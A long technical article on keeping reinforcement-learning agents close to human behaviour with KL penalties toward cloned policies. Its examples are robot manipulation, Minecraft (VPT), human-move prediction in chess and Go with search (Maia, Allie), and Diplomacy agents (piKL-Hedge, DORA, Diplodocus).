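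The main test used a simulated five-fingered hand that earned a reward only for success. Each task came with 25 human demonstrations and 500 attempts by a policy trained to imitate them. AWAC learned to turn a pen to a target position in 120,000 steps, the equivalent of 20 minutes of practice. Most other methods could not learn to open a door or move a ball in the time allowed. On three physical robots, AWAC improved steadily while the other methods improved slowly or not at all.

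AWAC differs in several ways from the methods it was compared with, so these results don't isolate the effect of the constraint. A comparison in the running task comes closer to doing so. A standard algorithm given the recorded data but no constraint did about as well as the same algorithm without the data.

AWAC keeps the robot's policy close to all the behaviour stored so far, a growing share of which comes from the robot's own attempts. If each attempt at the pen task lasts 200 steps, the demonstrations and the clone's attempts make up slightly under half of the stored data after 120,000 steps of practice. The pull toward human behaviour therefore weakens over time even if λ never changes.

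### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used an explicit KL term in training an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. The agent had 10 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20. It used a mouse and keyboard, choosing an action 20 times a second. Collecting one log of wood takes 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that attacks at random half the time would succeed about once in 10^18 tries.

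Many online videos show Minecraft being played, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. The researchers hired contractors to play while software recorded their actions, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of this data to infer actions from video. The network uses video from both before and after an action, which makes its task easier than predicting what a player will do next. The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a behavioural clone on the result. The clone could chop down trees, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44.

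After further cloning on videos of the early game, the agent began reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe. The training loss included

ρ · KL(τ ‖ π)

where τ is a frozen copy of the pretrained policy and ρ is the penalty weight. The anchor comes first, so this is forward KL. It replaced the usual entropy bonus, so when all actions seem equally good the agent does what a player would do instead of pressing keys at random. OpenAI, which developed VPT, expected human behaviour to be a much more helpful starting point for exploration than random actions.

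Baker and colleagues found that a high ρ kept the agent from fully pursuing the reward, while a low ρ let it forget what the clone had learned. So they started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each iteration. Over roughly 4,000 iterations, it fell to about 0.027.

| Item obtained within 10 minutes | Agent | People with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
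| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

An agent that started from random behaviour earned almost no reward. Another started from the human clone but trained without a KL term, and it stalled after 100,000 episodes. It obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which the clone could already produce.

This comparison used only one training run per version, and the learning rates differed. At the normal rate, the agent without the KL term did not even learn to collect logs. The researchers tried five rates for it and used the best, which was about a seventh of the normal rate. They suspect that the KL term also prevents harmful updates early in training, before the agent has learned to estimate values. Some of the term's benefit may therefore have come from making training more stable, even though the training algorithm already limited the size of each update.

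### Keeping skills and finding rewards

Both versions of the Minecraft agent began with the same human-like exploration. Baker and colleagues think the version without the KL term failed because it lost skills before it could use them. For example, the clone had seen players smelt iron in a furnace, but an agent has to obtain many other items before it can try this. A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so learning to chop wood can erase what the agent knew about furnaces. No reward corrects this because the agent hasn't reached a furnace yet.

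Suppose the clone smelts iron once in every 1,000 times it stands at a furnace with the right materials. An agent that reached this point 100,000 times would smelt iron about 100 times, which is enough to learn that smelting is rewarded. If earlier training had made smelting a thousand times less likely, the expected number of smelts would be 0.1, and the agent would probably never discover the reward.

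Preserving skills is a separate benefit from guiding exploration. An agent that starts with random weights has no skills to lose, but a KL term can still steer it toward actions that people find useful. An agent with frequent rewards may need little help exploring but still forget a skill it doesn't need for its current rewards. Smelting involves both benefits, because the agent must keep the skill to find the next reward.

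The KL term may protect such skills only indirectly. The algorithm usually computes it in the situations the agent meets, in which case it can't correct the agent's behaviour at a furnace before the agent gets there. Until then, it can still limit how far the shared weights drift.

Nair and colleagues saw a more sudden loss in their block-stacking experiments. They cloned the demonstrations, then began ordinary reinforcement learning with an untrained critic. The critic's bad estimates destroyed the cloned policy in the first round of training, and the final result was no better than cloning alone. In both studies, starting from human data was not enough. The same may be true of StarCraft, where AlphaStar's penalty improved an agent that started from human play.

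### Overconfident anchors

A KL term can do harm if the anchor is wrong and confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* shows that this happens readily with cloned policies. For a robot, the clone usually outputs a bell curve over actions, with mean μ₀ and width σ₀. Training fits the curve to the recorded actions in the recorded situations, but nothing controls its width elsewhere. The curve should be wide in unfamiliar situations, but in the experiments its width collapsed there, so the clone was most confident where it had the least information. A robot that explores will soon reach such situations, especially if it has only 25 demonstrations.

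If the agent's own policy is a bell curve with mean μ and width σ, the penalty for a single action dimension is

KL(π ‖ τ) = log( σ₀ / σ ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / ( 2σ₀² ) − 1/2

Suppose the agent's width σ is 0.1 and its mean differs from the anchor's by 0.2. If the anchor's width σ₀ is also 0.1, the divergence is 2. If σ₀ shrinks to 0.01, the divergence rises to about 247. The pull on the agent's action is proportional to 1/σ₀², so it becomes 100 times as strong, and the agent then has to copy even a bad guess from the anchor, whatever the reward.

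Setting a minimum width keeps the penalty finite, but the anchor still pulls the agent toward poor actions in situations the demonstrations never covered. Averaging several cloned networks didn't fully prevent the collapse.

The proposed remedy replaces the cloned network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain the less a new situation resembles the recorded ones. The KL term then keeps the agent close to the demonstrations where they are informative and leaves it freer elsewhere. With this change, the simulated hand opened the door in 90 per cent of attempts after 100,000 steps. AWAC needed four times as many steps to do as well.

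Another experiment on the door task isolated the effect of the widths. All the anchors had the same mean actions, which opened the door about 80 per cent of the time. Agents trained with widths from the Gaussian process succeeded nearly every time, while those trained with widths from neural networks succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time and eventually got worse. In this task, a KL penalty toward a fairly good policy could produce a much worse one purely because the anchor was overconfident.

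The remedy takes more computation. In the simulated running task with 15,000 recorded data points, a round of training took about 47 seconds instead of 12. The computation needed to evaluate the anchor grows with the square of the number of points, so the method suits a few dozen demonstrations better than a million StarCraft games.

### Corrections from people on physical robots

Recent work also builds anchors from corrections that people make during training. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot arm practise and takes over when it goes wrong. The algorithm, SiLRI, fits a bell curve to these interventions and 20 initial demonstrations, and updates the curve as more interventions arrive.

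Zhao and colleagues start from a KL constraint but replace it with a simpler one, because KL can grow without limit. The robot's action may differ from the average human action by no more than a multiple of the anchor's width in that situation. They show that, for bell curves, a KL limit implies a bound of this kind. The policy then minimises

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − μ₀(s)‖² ] / ( λ(s) + 1 )

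Here λ(s) is a penalty weight that another network learns for each situation. It rises when the robot strays beyond the tolerance and falls toward zero when the robot stays within it. The robot must therefore follow people closely where they act consistently, such as when they pick up a decorative knot, but it has more freedom where their actions vary, such as when they try to hang the knot on a small hook.

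An overconfident anchor would make this tolerance too small. The researchers found that the width could become extremely small during training, so they updated the anchor only after every 50 new samples.

They tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two types of robot arm. It reached 90 per cent success in at most half the time taken by HIL-SERL, a leading method that learns from human interventions without a constraint of this kind. On the knot task, SiLRI reached 100 per cent after an hour, while a method that only imitated the corrections fell to 40 per cent as flawed corrections accumulated. When the researchers moved the knot just before the robot grasped it, SiLRI succeeded in only about half of 15 attempts.

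The researchers also trained variants of SiLRI to close the lid of a bin. Without the imitation term, the robot took about 13 minutes longer to reach a similar final success rate. With a constant weight of 0.5, the robot learned quickly at first and then got worse as it received more poor corrections. When the weight was learned instead, its average in a cabinet-opening task rose above 1 early in training and later settled around 0.3.

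Inconsistency is an imperfect sign of poor human performance. People who split between two equally good routes around an obstacle would look inconsistent, and the average of the two routes might hit the obstacle. People can also make the same mistake every time, and the constraint would then push the robot to repeat it.

### Why designers loosen the penalty

A fixed penalty keeps lowering the agent's reward after it has learned what it needs from people. With λ at 0.5, the driver in the earlier example gets an average reward of about 1.0, but would get 2 by always making the unfamiliar manoeuvre. A light penalty can still let an agent improve on its anchor, as with driving agents that outperform a poor one. When demonstrations are few or flawed, though, designers often prefer a penalty that starts strong and weakens later in training, or one that varies with the quality of the human data.

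Another option is to loosen only part of the penalty. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) split the reverse KL penalty into a reward for actions that the anchor favours, λ log τ(a), and an entropy bonus, −λ log π(a), and gave each its own weight. They used this method to adapt simulated robots, already trained by reinforcement learning, to new requirements. Compared with an ordinary KL penalty, separate weights raised the total reward by 39 per cent for a four-legged robot, 14 per cent for a hopping one and 1 per cent for a running one. However, the hopping robot had scored higher before either method changed it.

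Loosening the penalty would be counterproductive if the aim were to model people. If a designer reduced the driver's λ from 0.5 at the rate used in Minecraft, the unfamiliar manoeuvre would become the driver's most probable action after about 2,450 iterations, and accuracy in predicting human actions would fall sharply.

Filters cause a similar problem because they discard human mistakes, which a model of people has to predict. An accurate model of the people who slid the puck would miss the target in 93 of 100 attempts. In Minecraft, players press nothing 35 per cent of the time. Early clones pressed nothing much more often, sometimes over 95 per cent of the time, so Baker and colleagues removed the idle moments from the training data. That made the clone better at crafting but less accurate as a model of how people spend their time.

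The clone's predictions of the contractors' actions began to get worse after 7 of the 30 passes through the video data, but later versions were better starting points for further training. The predictions may have worsened simply because the contractors' games looked different from online videos. Even so, choosing the version that best predicted the contractors' actions would have meant stopping too early.

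When the behaviour is itself the goal, the penalty's weight has to stay high enough to preserve it. In *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, Maree and Omlin (2022) trained an agent on a small grid to avoid left turns. They used a squared-error penalty toward hand-written action probabilities and kept the penalty's weight constant. When the destination was on the left, the trained agent reached it by a series of right turns.

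## Predicting human moves with search in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues used KL penalties to model people, so they tested how well their agents predicted human moves as well as how well they played. They applied the penalty at a different stage from AlphaStar, during search, after the neural networks had finished training. In search, the agent looks ahead through possible continuations before it chooses a move. Their 2022 abstract gives the aim as accurately modelling strong human players. Cloning alone falls short of this in one respect, because the clones lose too many games.

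### Why clones of strong players play worse

Maia, introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), was the most accurate predictor of human chess moves at the time. It is a family of nine behavioural clones, each trained on Lichess games between players with similar Elo ratings. Maia1100 imitates players rated 1100 to 1199, and Maia1900 imitates players rated 1900 to 1999.

The weakest Maia models seem to play better than the people they imitate, provided they stick closely to their most probable moves. Weak players make many different mistakes, and most of these never become the most probable move. But each step up in the players' ratings adds much less to the model's strength, and Maia1900 plays clearly below the level of the people it learned from, except in bullet chess, where players have almost no time to think. Models trained to imitate top Go players have also not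 got past a middling expert level on online servers.

The bullet exception suggests that the clones lack calculation. A strong player with time to think will reject a natural-looking move after working out that it loses a piece, but a clone does the same fixed amount of computation in every position and may still give that move some probability. Suppose that at every turn a clone gives a 2 per cent probability to a blunder the player would never make. Its most probable move need not change, so its accuracy at predicting human moves can stay the same. But if it samples its moves from these probabilities, it will blunder at least once in 55 per cent of 40-move games.

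### How tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses to look ahead, does some of this calculation. It needs a policy τ, which gives the probability of each move, and a value network, which estimates the result of the game from any position on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Jacob and colleagues used networks trained on human games for both.

The search runs in rounds. Each round starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest score on

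Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / ( 1 + n(a) )

Here n(a) is the number of times the search has tried move a from this position, N is the total for all moves, and Q(a) is the average value found after a so far. The constant c sets how much weight the policy gets. The search then applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, from the opponent's point of view, and continues until it reaches a position it has not visited. The value network evaluates that position, and the search includes the result in the average for every move on the path.

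The second term is large for moves that people often play and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search visits the move, so the search keeps returning to a popular move only if its average value stays high. When the search ends, the agent's probability for each move is that move's share of the visits. Jacob and colleagues ran only 50 rounds per move, whereas engines built for strength examine tens of thousands of positions or more.

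DeepMind's researchers designed this rule by hand, without a KL penalty in mind. Grill and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that it nevertheless approximately maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(τ ‖ π)

where π(a) is the share of visits. The penalty is a forward KL. To see the connection, take the derivative of this objective with respect to π(a), which is

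Q(a) + λ · τ(a) / π(a)

The search chooses moves by this score, if we add one visit to every count and set λ to c√N / (N + k), where k is the number of legal moves. Each round therefore goes to the move whose probability, if raised slightly, would increase the objective most. Once the shares settle, the expression has the same value α for every move, and solving for π(a) gives λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a)), the forward KL solution from the driving example.

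The main text of the paper by Jacob and colleagues has a plus sign before the KL term. This appears to be a misprint, since a plus would reward the agent without limit for abandoning moves that people play. In the main text, λ also grows with the number of rounds. But in the appendix, as in the paper by Grill and colleagues, λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of that number, so more search means a lighter penalty. With 50 rounds, the appendix's formula gives λ = c/7.

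Suppose the clone gives a capture 60 per cent and a retreat 40 per cent, and the search values the capture at −0.2 and the retreat at 0.2. In the exact solution, the retreat rises to 47 per cent at c = 10, 70 per cent at c = 2 and 90 per cent at c = 0.5. In AlphaZero the policy τ comes from self-play, so the penalty pulls the search toward human play only when a human clone replaces τ.

### Accuracy and strength in chess and Go

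Jacob and colleagues tested search with Maia in chess and with their own clone in Go. They trained the Go clone on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and used games from 2015 and 2016 for testing. In chess, they excluded the first ten moves of each game (five per player) and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Each win rate in the table comes from 1,000 games against the clone without search, with a draw counting as half a win.

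| Setting | Chess accuracy (Maia1900) | Chess win rate | Go accuracy | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

At the best setting, search raised accuracy by 1.1 points in chess and 0.7 in Go. The standard errors are about 0.1 or less, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. With search, Maia1900 predicts about one more move correctly in every 90. The gain in strength is much larger. Under the rating formula, a win rate of 88 per cent corresponds to an advantage of about 350 points. Jacob and colleagues judge that Maia1900 is hundreds of points weaker than the players it imitates, so this amount of search could plausibly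 close the gap, but they did not test this by playing the agent against people.

Accuracy and strength rise together as c falls to 2. Below that, the agent keeps getting stronger but predicts people less accurately because it finds good moves that its human counterparts miss, and at c = 0.5 it predicts them worse than the clone does. An earlier study of Maia found that search significantly harmed its predictions, but the study used a standard engine's settings, so the penalty may have been too light.

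The benefit depended on whose moves the agent was predicting. Maia1100 gained only 0.2 points at its best setting and lost 3.7 at c = 0.5, while Maia1500 gained 0.5 at best. Search also helped each model more with players rated above those it had learned from. Maia1900 gained more in slower games, with an improvement of 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in games of 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, although the second figure is uncertain by half a point or more. These results fit the idea that search stands in for human calculation, which strong players do more of when they have time.

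Search improved the rest of the predicted distribution as well as the top move. Jacob and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the moves people actually played. They calculated the probabilities from the exact forward KL solution, using the values from the search, rather than from visit counts. A 50-round search may never visit the move a person chose, and visit counts would then give that move a probability of zero, making the cross-entropy infinite. Cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia1900 and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go, so the typical probability given to the human move rose by 2 to 3 per cent.

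Strong programs that are not anchored to human play predict people's moves much less accurately. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a leading Go program that learned by self-play, and found that the versions matched about 35, 43 and 43 per cent of the professionals' moves.

### Diplomacy without talk

In chess and Go, players take turns and can see the whole board, but in Diplomacy they move at the same time, so the value of an action depends on choices the other players haven't yet revealed.

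Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe with 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Each of the seven players commands armies and fleets. Every turn, the players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal all the orders together. A unit can hold its position, move or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. A player who controls 18 supply centres wins. If the remaining players agree to a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares, so ten centres count four times as much as five. Seven equally good players would each average a score of 14.3 per cent.

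The designer of Diplomacy made it hard to win without other players' help. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. No-press Diplomacy forbids communication, so players have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. Predicting people therefore matters even for an agent whose only goal is to win.

Ordinary tree search can't find good policies for simultaneous moves, because a player who always gives the best-looking order becomes predictable and opponents can exploit this. The search has to look for an equilibrium instead.

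### The piKL-Hedge algorithm

Jacob and colleagues built their method on Hedge, a standard algorithm that finds equilibria by simulating a game repeatedly. In each round, Hedge gives more probability to actions that would have done well in earlier rounds. Their version, piKL-Hedge, adds a KL penalty toward a human anchor.

Each player has a running total CV(a) for every available action, which starts at zero. In round t, the algorithm sets that player's policy to

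π(a) ∝ exp( [ η · CV(a) + tλη · log τ(a) ] / ( 1 + tλη ) )

The agent draws an action from this policy and draws actions for the other players in the same way. For every action a, including those it did not draw, it then adds to CV(a) the reward that a would have earned against the other players' actions. The agent's final policy is the average of its policies from all the rounds.

The total CV(a) favours actions that have earned more, and log τ(a) favours actions that people choose. The learning rate η controls how strongly the early rounds affect the policy. Setting λ to zero removes the anchor and leaves ordinary Hedge.

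After many rounds the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the exponent approaches CV(a)/(tλ) + log τ(a). Since CV(a)/t is close to Q(a), the average reward for action a so far, the policy approaches τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ ) / Z, the reverse KL solution for a single decision. Unlike in a single decision, Q(a) keeps changing as the other players adjust their policies. Jacob and colleagues used reverse KL here because it made the algorithm easier to analyse and program.

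Suppose people support an ally 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent of the time, and attacking has averaged a score of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for supporting. The agent attacks about 29 per cent of the time at λ = 0.1 and almost always at λ = 0.001.

### What the theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues prove two results about the final policy. Both rely on regret, the difference between what a player earned over all the rounds, after subtracting the penalty, and what the best single policy would have earned. With a suitable learning rate, total regret R after T rounds grows only with the logarithm of T, so average regret per round falls toward zero.

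One theorem limits how far the final policy π̄ can be from the anchor in a game with any number of players:

KL(π̄ ‖ τ) ≤ ( R/T + D ) / λ

Here D is the largest possible difference between two rewards. In the long run, the distance is at most D/λ, because copying the anchor incurs no penalty and no other policy can gain more than D in reward. A penalty larger than D would therefore exceed any gain in reward.

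Diplomacy scores lie between 0 and 1, so the limit is 10 at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 at λ = 0.001. Even a limit of 10 is loose, because an agent could stay within it while always choosing an order that people give once in 22,000 turns. The theorem describes how the limit changes with λ, but only experiments can show whether the agent plays like people at either setting.

The other theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which both players use the algorithm. Their average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain more than λβ by switching to another policy. Here β is log(1/τ(a)) for the action a with the lowest probability under the anchor policy τ, and if λβ differs between the players, the larger value applies. If that lowest probability is one in a thousand, a player could gain at most 0.69 at λ = 0.1 and 0.007 at λ = 0.001. A strong human anchor can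 therefore leave a player open to exploitation. The result doesn't extend to Diplomacy.

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL-Hedge converges to a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe people who usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. In this equilibrium, the probability of an action falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best one, given that everyone else makes mistakes in the same way. Two equally bad mistakes are therefore equally likely, whereas with a human anchor, a mistake that people often make is more likely than an equally bad one that they rarely make.

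Jacob and colleagues tried the uniform anchor in Colonel Blotto, a small game in which two players divide coins among several battlefields. As λ rose, the policy moved closer to the anchor and became easier to exploit, as expected from the theorems.

### A stronger agent that still plays like people

For Diplomacy, the researchers first cloned human play. On each turn, the agent draws up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from the clone. A value network, also trained on human games, scores the positions that could result. The agent then runs 512 rounds of piKL-Hedge on this one-turn game, with the clone as the anchor.

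The researchers compared it with agents that used ordinary Hedge or regret matching, another algorithm for finding equilibria. These agents also benefited from human data, because they drew their candidate orders from the same clone and used the same value network, but they lacked the penalty. The researchers measured how well each agent predicted the order for each unit in 226 held-out human games, and how well it scored in 700 games against six copies of the clone.

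At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone, across players of different strengths, and matched its cross-entropy. It scored roughly 20 per cent, about 1.4 times the 14.3 per cent that another copy of the clone would average. At λ = 0.001, the agent beat unregularised search by about 5 per cent in score and 6 per cent in accuracy.

With a penalty weight of 0.001, the anchor favours an order that people give 100 times as often as another by the equivalent of only 0.005 in expected score. The effect of such a small penalty on accuracy suggests that many orders have almost the same estimated value. Even a light anchor then determines the choice, as it did between the two sides of the road.

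The evidence that the light penalty improves strength is weaker. In another test, the researchers drew the seven players in each game at random from a pool of eight agents. The agent with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9 per cent and regret matching averaged 31.3 per cent, each with a standard error of 0.7, so the gap could be due to chance. Both did far better than the clone, which averaged 7.9 per cent.

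Agents trained by self-play predicted human moves poorly. DORA, which learned without human data, predicted 29.1 per cent of orders correctly. A related agent that started from a human policy predicted 37.8 per cent. Starting from human play did not keep this agent human-like once training rewarded it only for its score.

Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly improve on the clone's accuracy in Diplomacy. This may be because the agent looked only one turn ahead, so it added little of the deeper planning that seems to distinguish strong chess players from their clones. Search with the penalty did strengthen play without reducing accuracy. Jacob and colleagues report a similar result in the cooperative card game Hanabi, and Bakhtin and colleagues later used the same penalty in self-play training for Diplomacy.

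### Whether search still helps newer chess models

Since then, better clones have raised accuracy in chess by more than search did. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the separate Maia models with one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Its accuracy averaged 53.25 per cent across three skill groups, compared with 51.39 per cent for the best single Maia model. They attribute 73 per cent of the improvement to the new design and the rest to more training data.

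Maia-2's predictions also change more sensibly with skill. In 27 per cent of positions, the probability it gives the correct move rises steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1 per cent for the original Maia models. Those separate models could predict that players at one level would find a move and players at the next level up would miss it. Tang and colleagues did not use search, though they note that it could help with proper regularisation.

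Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, added search to a stronger clone. Their agent, Allie, is a network of the kind used for language models. From the sequence of moves so far, it predicts the next move, how long the player will think about it, and who will win. Allie searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, averaging 50 rounds of search per move.

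Search raised Allie's overall accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent, and the improvement appeared at ratings of 2300 and above. Its effect on playing strength was much greater. Zhang and colleagues had four versions of Allie and the original Maia models play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess, and measured how closely each system matched its opponents' level.

| Version of Allie | Average gap from opponents' level | Level against 2500-rated players |
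|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 points | 2136 |
| 50 rounds for every move | 80 points | 2318 |
| Rounds matched to thinking time | 49 points | 2528 |

Jacob and colleagues had not run this test against people. Its results support their view that search from a human prior can restore much of the strength that cloning loses. They also show that two agents with nearly the same prediction accuracy can differ in strength by almost 400 points.

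Maia-3, the model in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), then outperformed Allie without using search. It represents each of the 64 squares separately and adapts to the ways pieces move between them. Its input includes the seven previous positions, which can reveal a player's plan. The following results are all for the same 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes.

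| Model | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the model nearest the player's rating | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1% |

Monroe and colleagues describe the accuracy gain that Jacob and colleagues got from search as slight, which is fair compared with the 5.5-point gap between Maia and Maia-3. Search may have helped the original Maia partly by making up for a weak network. But the table compares a good clone without search to a weaker clone with search, so we can't tell from it whether search would improve Maia-3.

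Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested this directly. Maia-3 proposes its 16 most probable moves, and the chess engine Stockfish evaluates each one. A small network trained on human games then turns these evaluations into a correction δ(a) for each move, which gives

p(a) = τ(a) · exp( δ(a) ) / Z

The reverse KL solution has the same form, with δ(a) equal to Q(a)/λ. If the penalty's weight is fixed, a given difference in value has the same influence in every position. Carlson's network, by contrast, can learn from the data when strong players are likely to see what the engine finds. The experiment therefore tests whether search contains useful information about human moves, but it doesn't test a fixed penalty.

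For players rated above 3000 in blitz, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent and cross-entropy fell by 18.5 per cent. Cross-entropy fell by 11.6 per cent at ratings of 2900 to 3000, 4.2 per cent at 2800 to 2900, and 0.4 per cent just below 2800. The sudden change at 2800 is partly an artefact, because Carlson ran Stockfish on all positions from players above 2800 but only on slower games below that. The small gain in blitz below 2800 is therefore weak evidence about whether search would help there.

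Better evidence comes from a controlled comparison in which Carlson trained two versions of the network on the same moves by players rated above 2800, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced cross-entropy by 2.3 per cent at 2800 to 2900, 5.1 per cent at 2900 to 3000, and 9.6 per cent above 3000. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5 per cent. The benefit was greatest, at 41 per cent, in positions where Maia-3's most probable move was a tactical mistake that the player avoided, the kind of mistake a clone would make if it could not calculate.

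Some top-rated Lichess accounts belong to programs or to people who secretly consult them, and an engine would help to predict their moves. Carlson removed declared bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, which together made up at least 76 per cent of the raw data for ratings above 3000. Undetected cheats could still inflate the result, and only 105 players remained above 3000.

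Go professionals in 2014 and 2015 had no superhuman programs to consult, so their games provide a useful check. In Carlson's experiments, search reduced cross-entropy by 1.8 per cent for these players and by 2.2 per cent for professionals in 2025, and the difference between the two figures is well within the margin of error. For strong amateurs the effect was close to zero. The claim that search improves prediction has therefore held up for experts in both games, even with a much better clone in chess. For most other players, a better clone has improved prediction far more than search has.

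Models can also improve by learning about individual players. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to particular players using only a few of their games. In Carlson's work, giving the network a short numerical description of each player's style added only 0.2 points of accuracy for players rated above 3000, on top of the gain from search.

No model can predict human moves with close to 100 per cent accuracy, because even the same person won't always play the same move in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises accuracy as a measure because it depends only on the most probable move and so misses the natural variety of human choices.

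## Diplomacy agents trained by self-play and tested against people

Jacob and colleagues applied their penalty only during search, using networks trained to imitate people. Improving those networks through self-play should make an agent stronger, but earlier Diplomacy agents trained by self-play had learned strategies that worked mainly with copies of themselves.

### Strong only among its copies

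In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA without human data. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA considers only a small set of candidates. One network proposes them, and a value network estimates how well each player will do from the positions that could follow. DORA searches for an approximate equilibrium among the candidates, and both networks learn from the result. To find good orders that the proposal network has missed, the algorithm takes promising combinations, randomly changes the orders of neighbouring units, and adds to the candidates the variation that does best against the other players' current policies.

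In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78 per cent, after a correction for luck, over 26 games against five leading players. One was ranked first in the world on the website where they played, and all five could practise against DORA beforehand as much as they liked.

In the seven-player game, the researchers played one agent against six copies of another, so an equal share of the score is 14.3 per cent. SearchBot is an earlier agent that combines search with networks trained on human games.

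| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA scored less than an equal share against six human-like SearchBots, though more than the 2.1 per cent scored by a clone without search. Yet it beat the same kind of agent easily when its own copies filled the other seats. The bottom two rows are the best evidence that conventions are the problem. The two runs used the same algorithm and differed only in their random starting point, but each agent did badly among copies of the other.

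Support orders help explain this. Suppose two allies can capture a province if one attacks and the other supports the attack. Each can take either role, but the attack fails if both choose the same one. Agents that train together settle on a division of roles, and a newcomer who expects a different division wastes its own turns and its allies'.

### Why a human starting point wears off

An obvious remedy is to start self-play from a human clone. In the DORA paper, Bakhtin and colleagues tried this with deep Nash value iteration (DNVI), which is DORA's training without the random variations. They also tried a version that took its candidate orders from the unchanged clone throughout training. This version still trained a new proposal network, but used it only in the final tests.

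| Agent | Training updates | Score against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| DNVI | 100,000 | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 300,000 | 18.6% |
| DNVI with candidates from the clone | 50,000 | 36.3% |
| DNVI with candidates from the clone | 100,000 | 34.3% |
| DNVI with candidates from the clone | 300,000 | 28.4% |

Starting from human play helped a great deal, but further training then lowered the scores. The drop for ordinary DNVI is within the margin of error, but the drop from 36.3 to 28.4 per cent is about 2.4 standard errors. The researchers therefore got their best agent by partly blocking its learning and stopping its training early. It still scored only 3.2 per cent against six copies of DORA.

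Bakhtin and colleagues measured the drift more directly in 2022. At intervals during training, they tested how well each agent's proposal network predicted people's orders in about 630 held-out games, and what the agent scored against six copies of HedgeBot, a newer search agent built on human data. DNVI began as a clone, but it became less accurate at predicting people's orders as training went on. Their new agent, Diplodocus-High, also began as a clone, but it trained with a KL penalty toward that clone. Its accuracy stayed high while its score rose well above an equal share. Every agent used the same search settings in these tests, so the differences came from training.

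After the first update, nothing in DNVI's objective refers to people. Many orders have nearly the same value, so small errors in the value network can determine which one the search selects. The proposal network learns to copy that choice, and the other players, which are copies of the agent, adapt to it. Their adaptation makes the selected order better than the human one, even if it was originally no better.

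The Minecraft agent trained without a KL term also lost what it had learned from people, but the loss was visible because the agent missed rewards. In Diplomacy self-play, the copies of the agent change together, so it can keep winning its share of training games while becoming harder for a person to work with, and a designer who watched only the training score would not notice.

### A population with different penalty weights

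To train Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues developed a variant of piKL-Hedge called distributional lambda piKL, or DiL-piKL. In piKL-Hedge, each player has one penalty weight for the whole search. In DiL-piKL, each player draws a new λ from a fixed probability distribution in every round and then uses the policy

π(a) ∝ exp( [ Q(a) + λ · log τ(a) ] / ( κ + λ ) )

Here Q(a) is the average reward that action a would have earned in earlier rounds, τ is the human clone, and κ is a number that shrinks toward zero as the search continues. A player who draws a high λ behaves almost like the clone, while one who draws a low λ mostly picks the action with the highest Q(a). The agent therefore plans for players ranging from near-clones to near-optimisers, without knowing which kind it faces.

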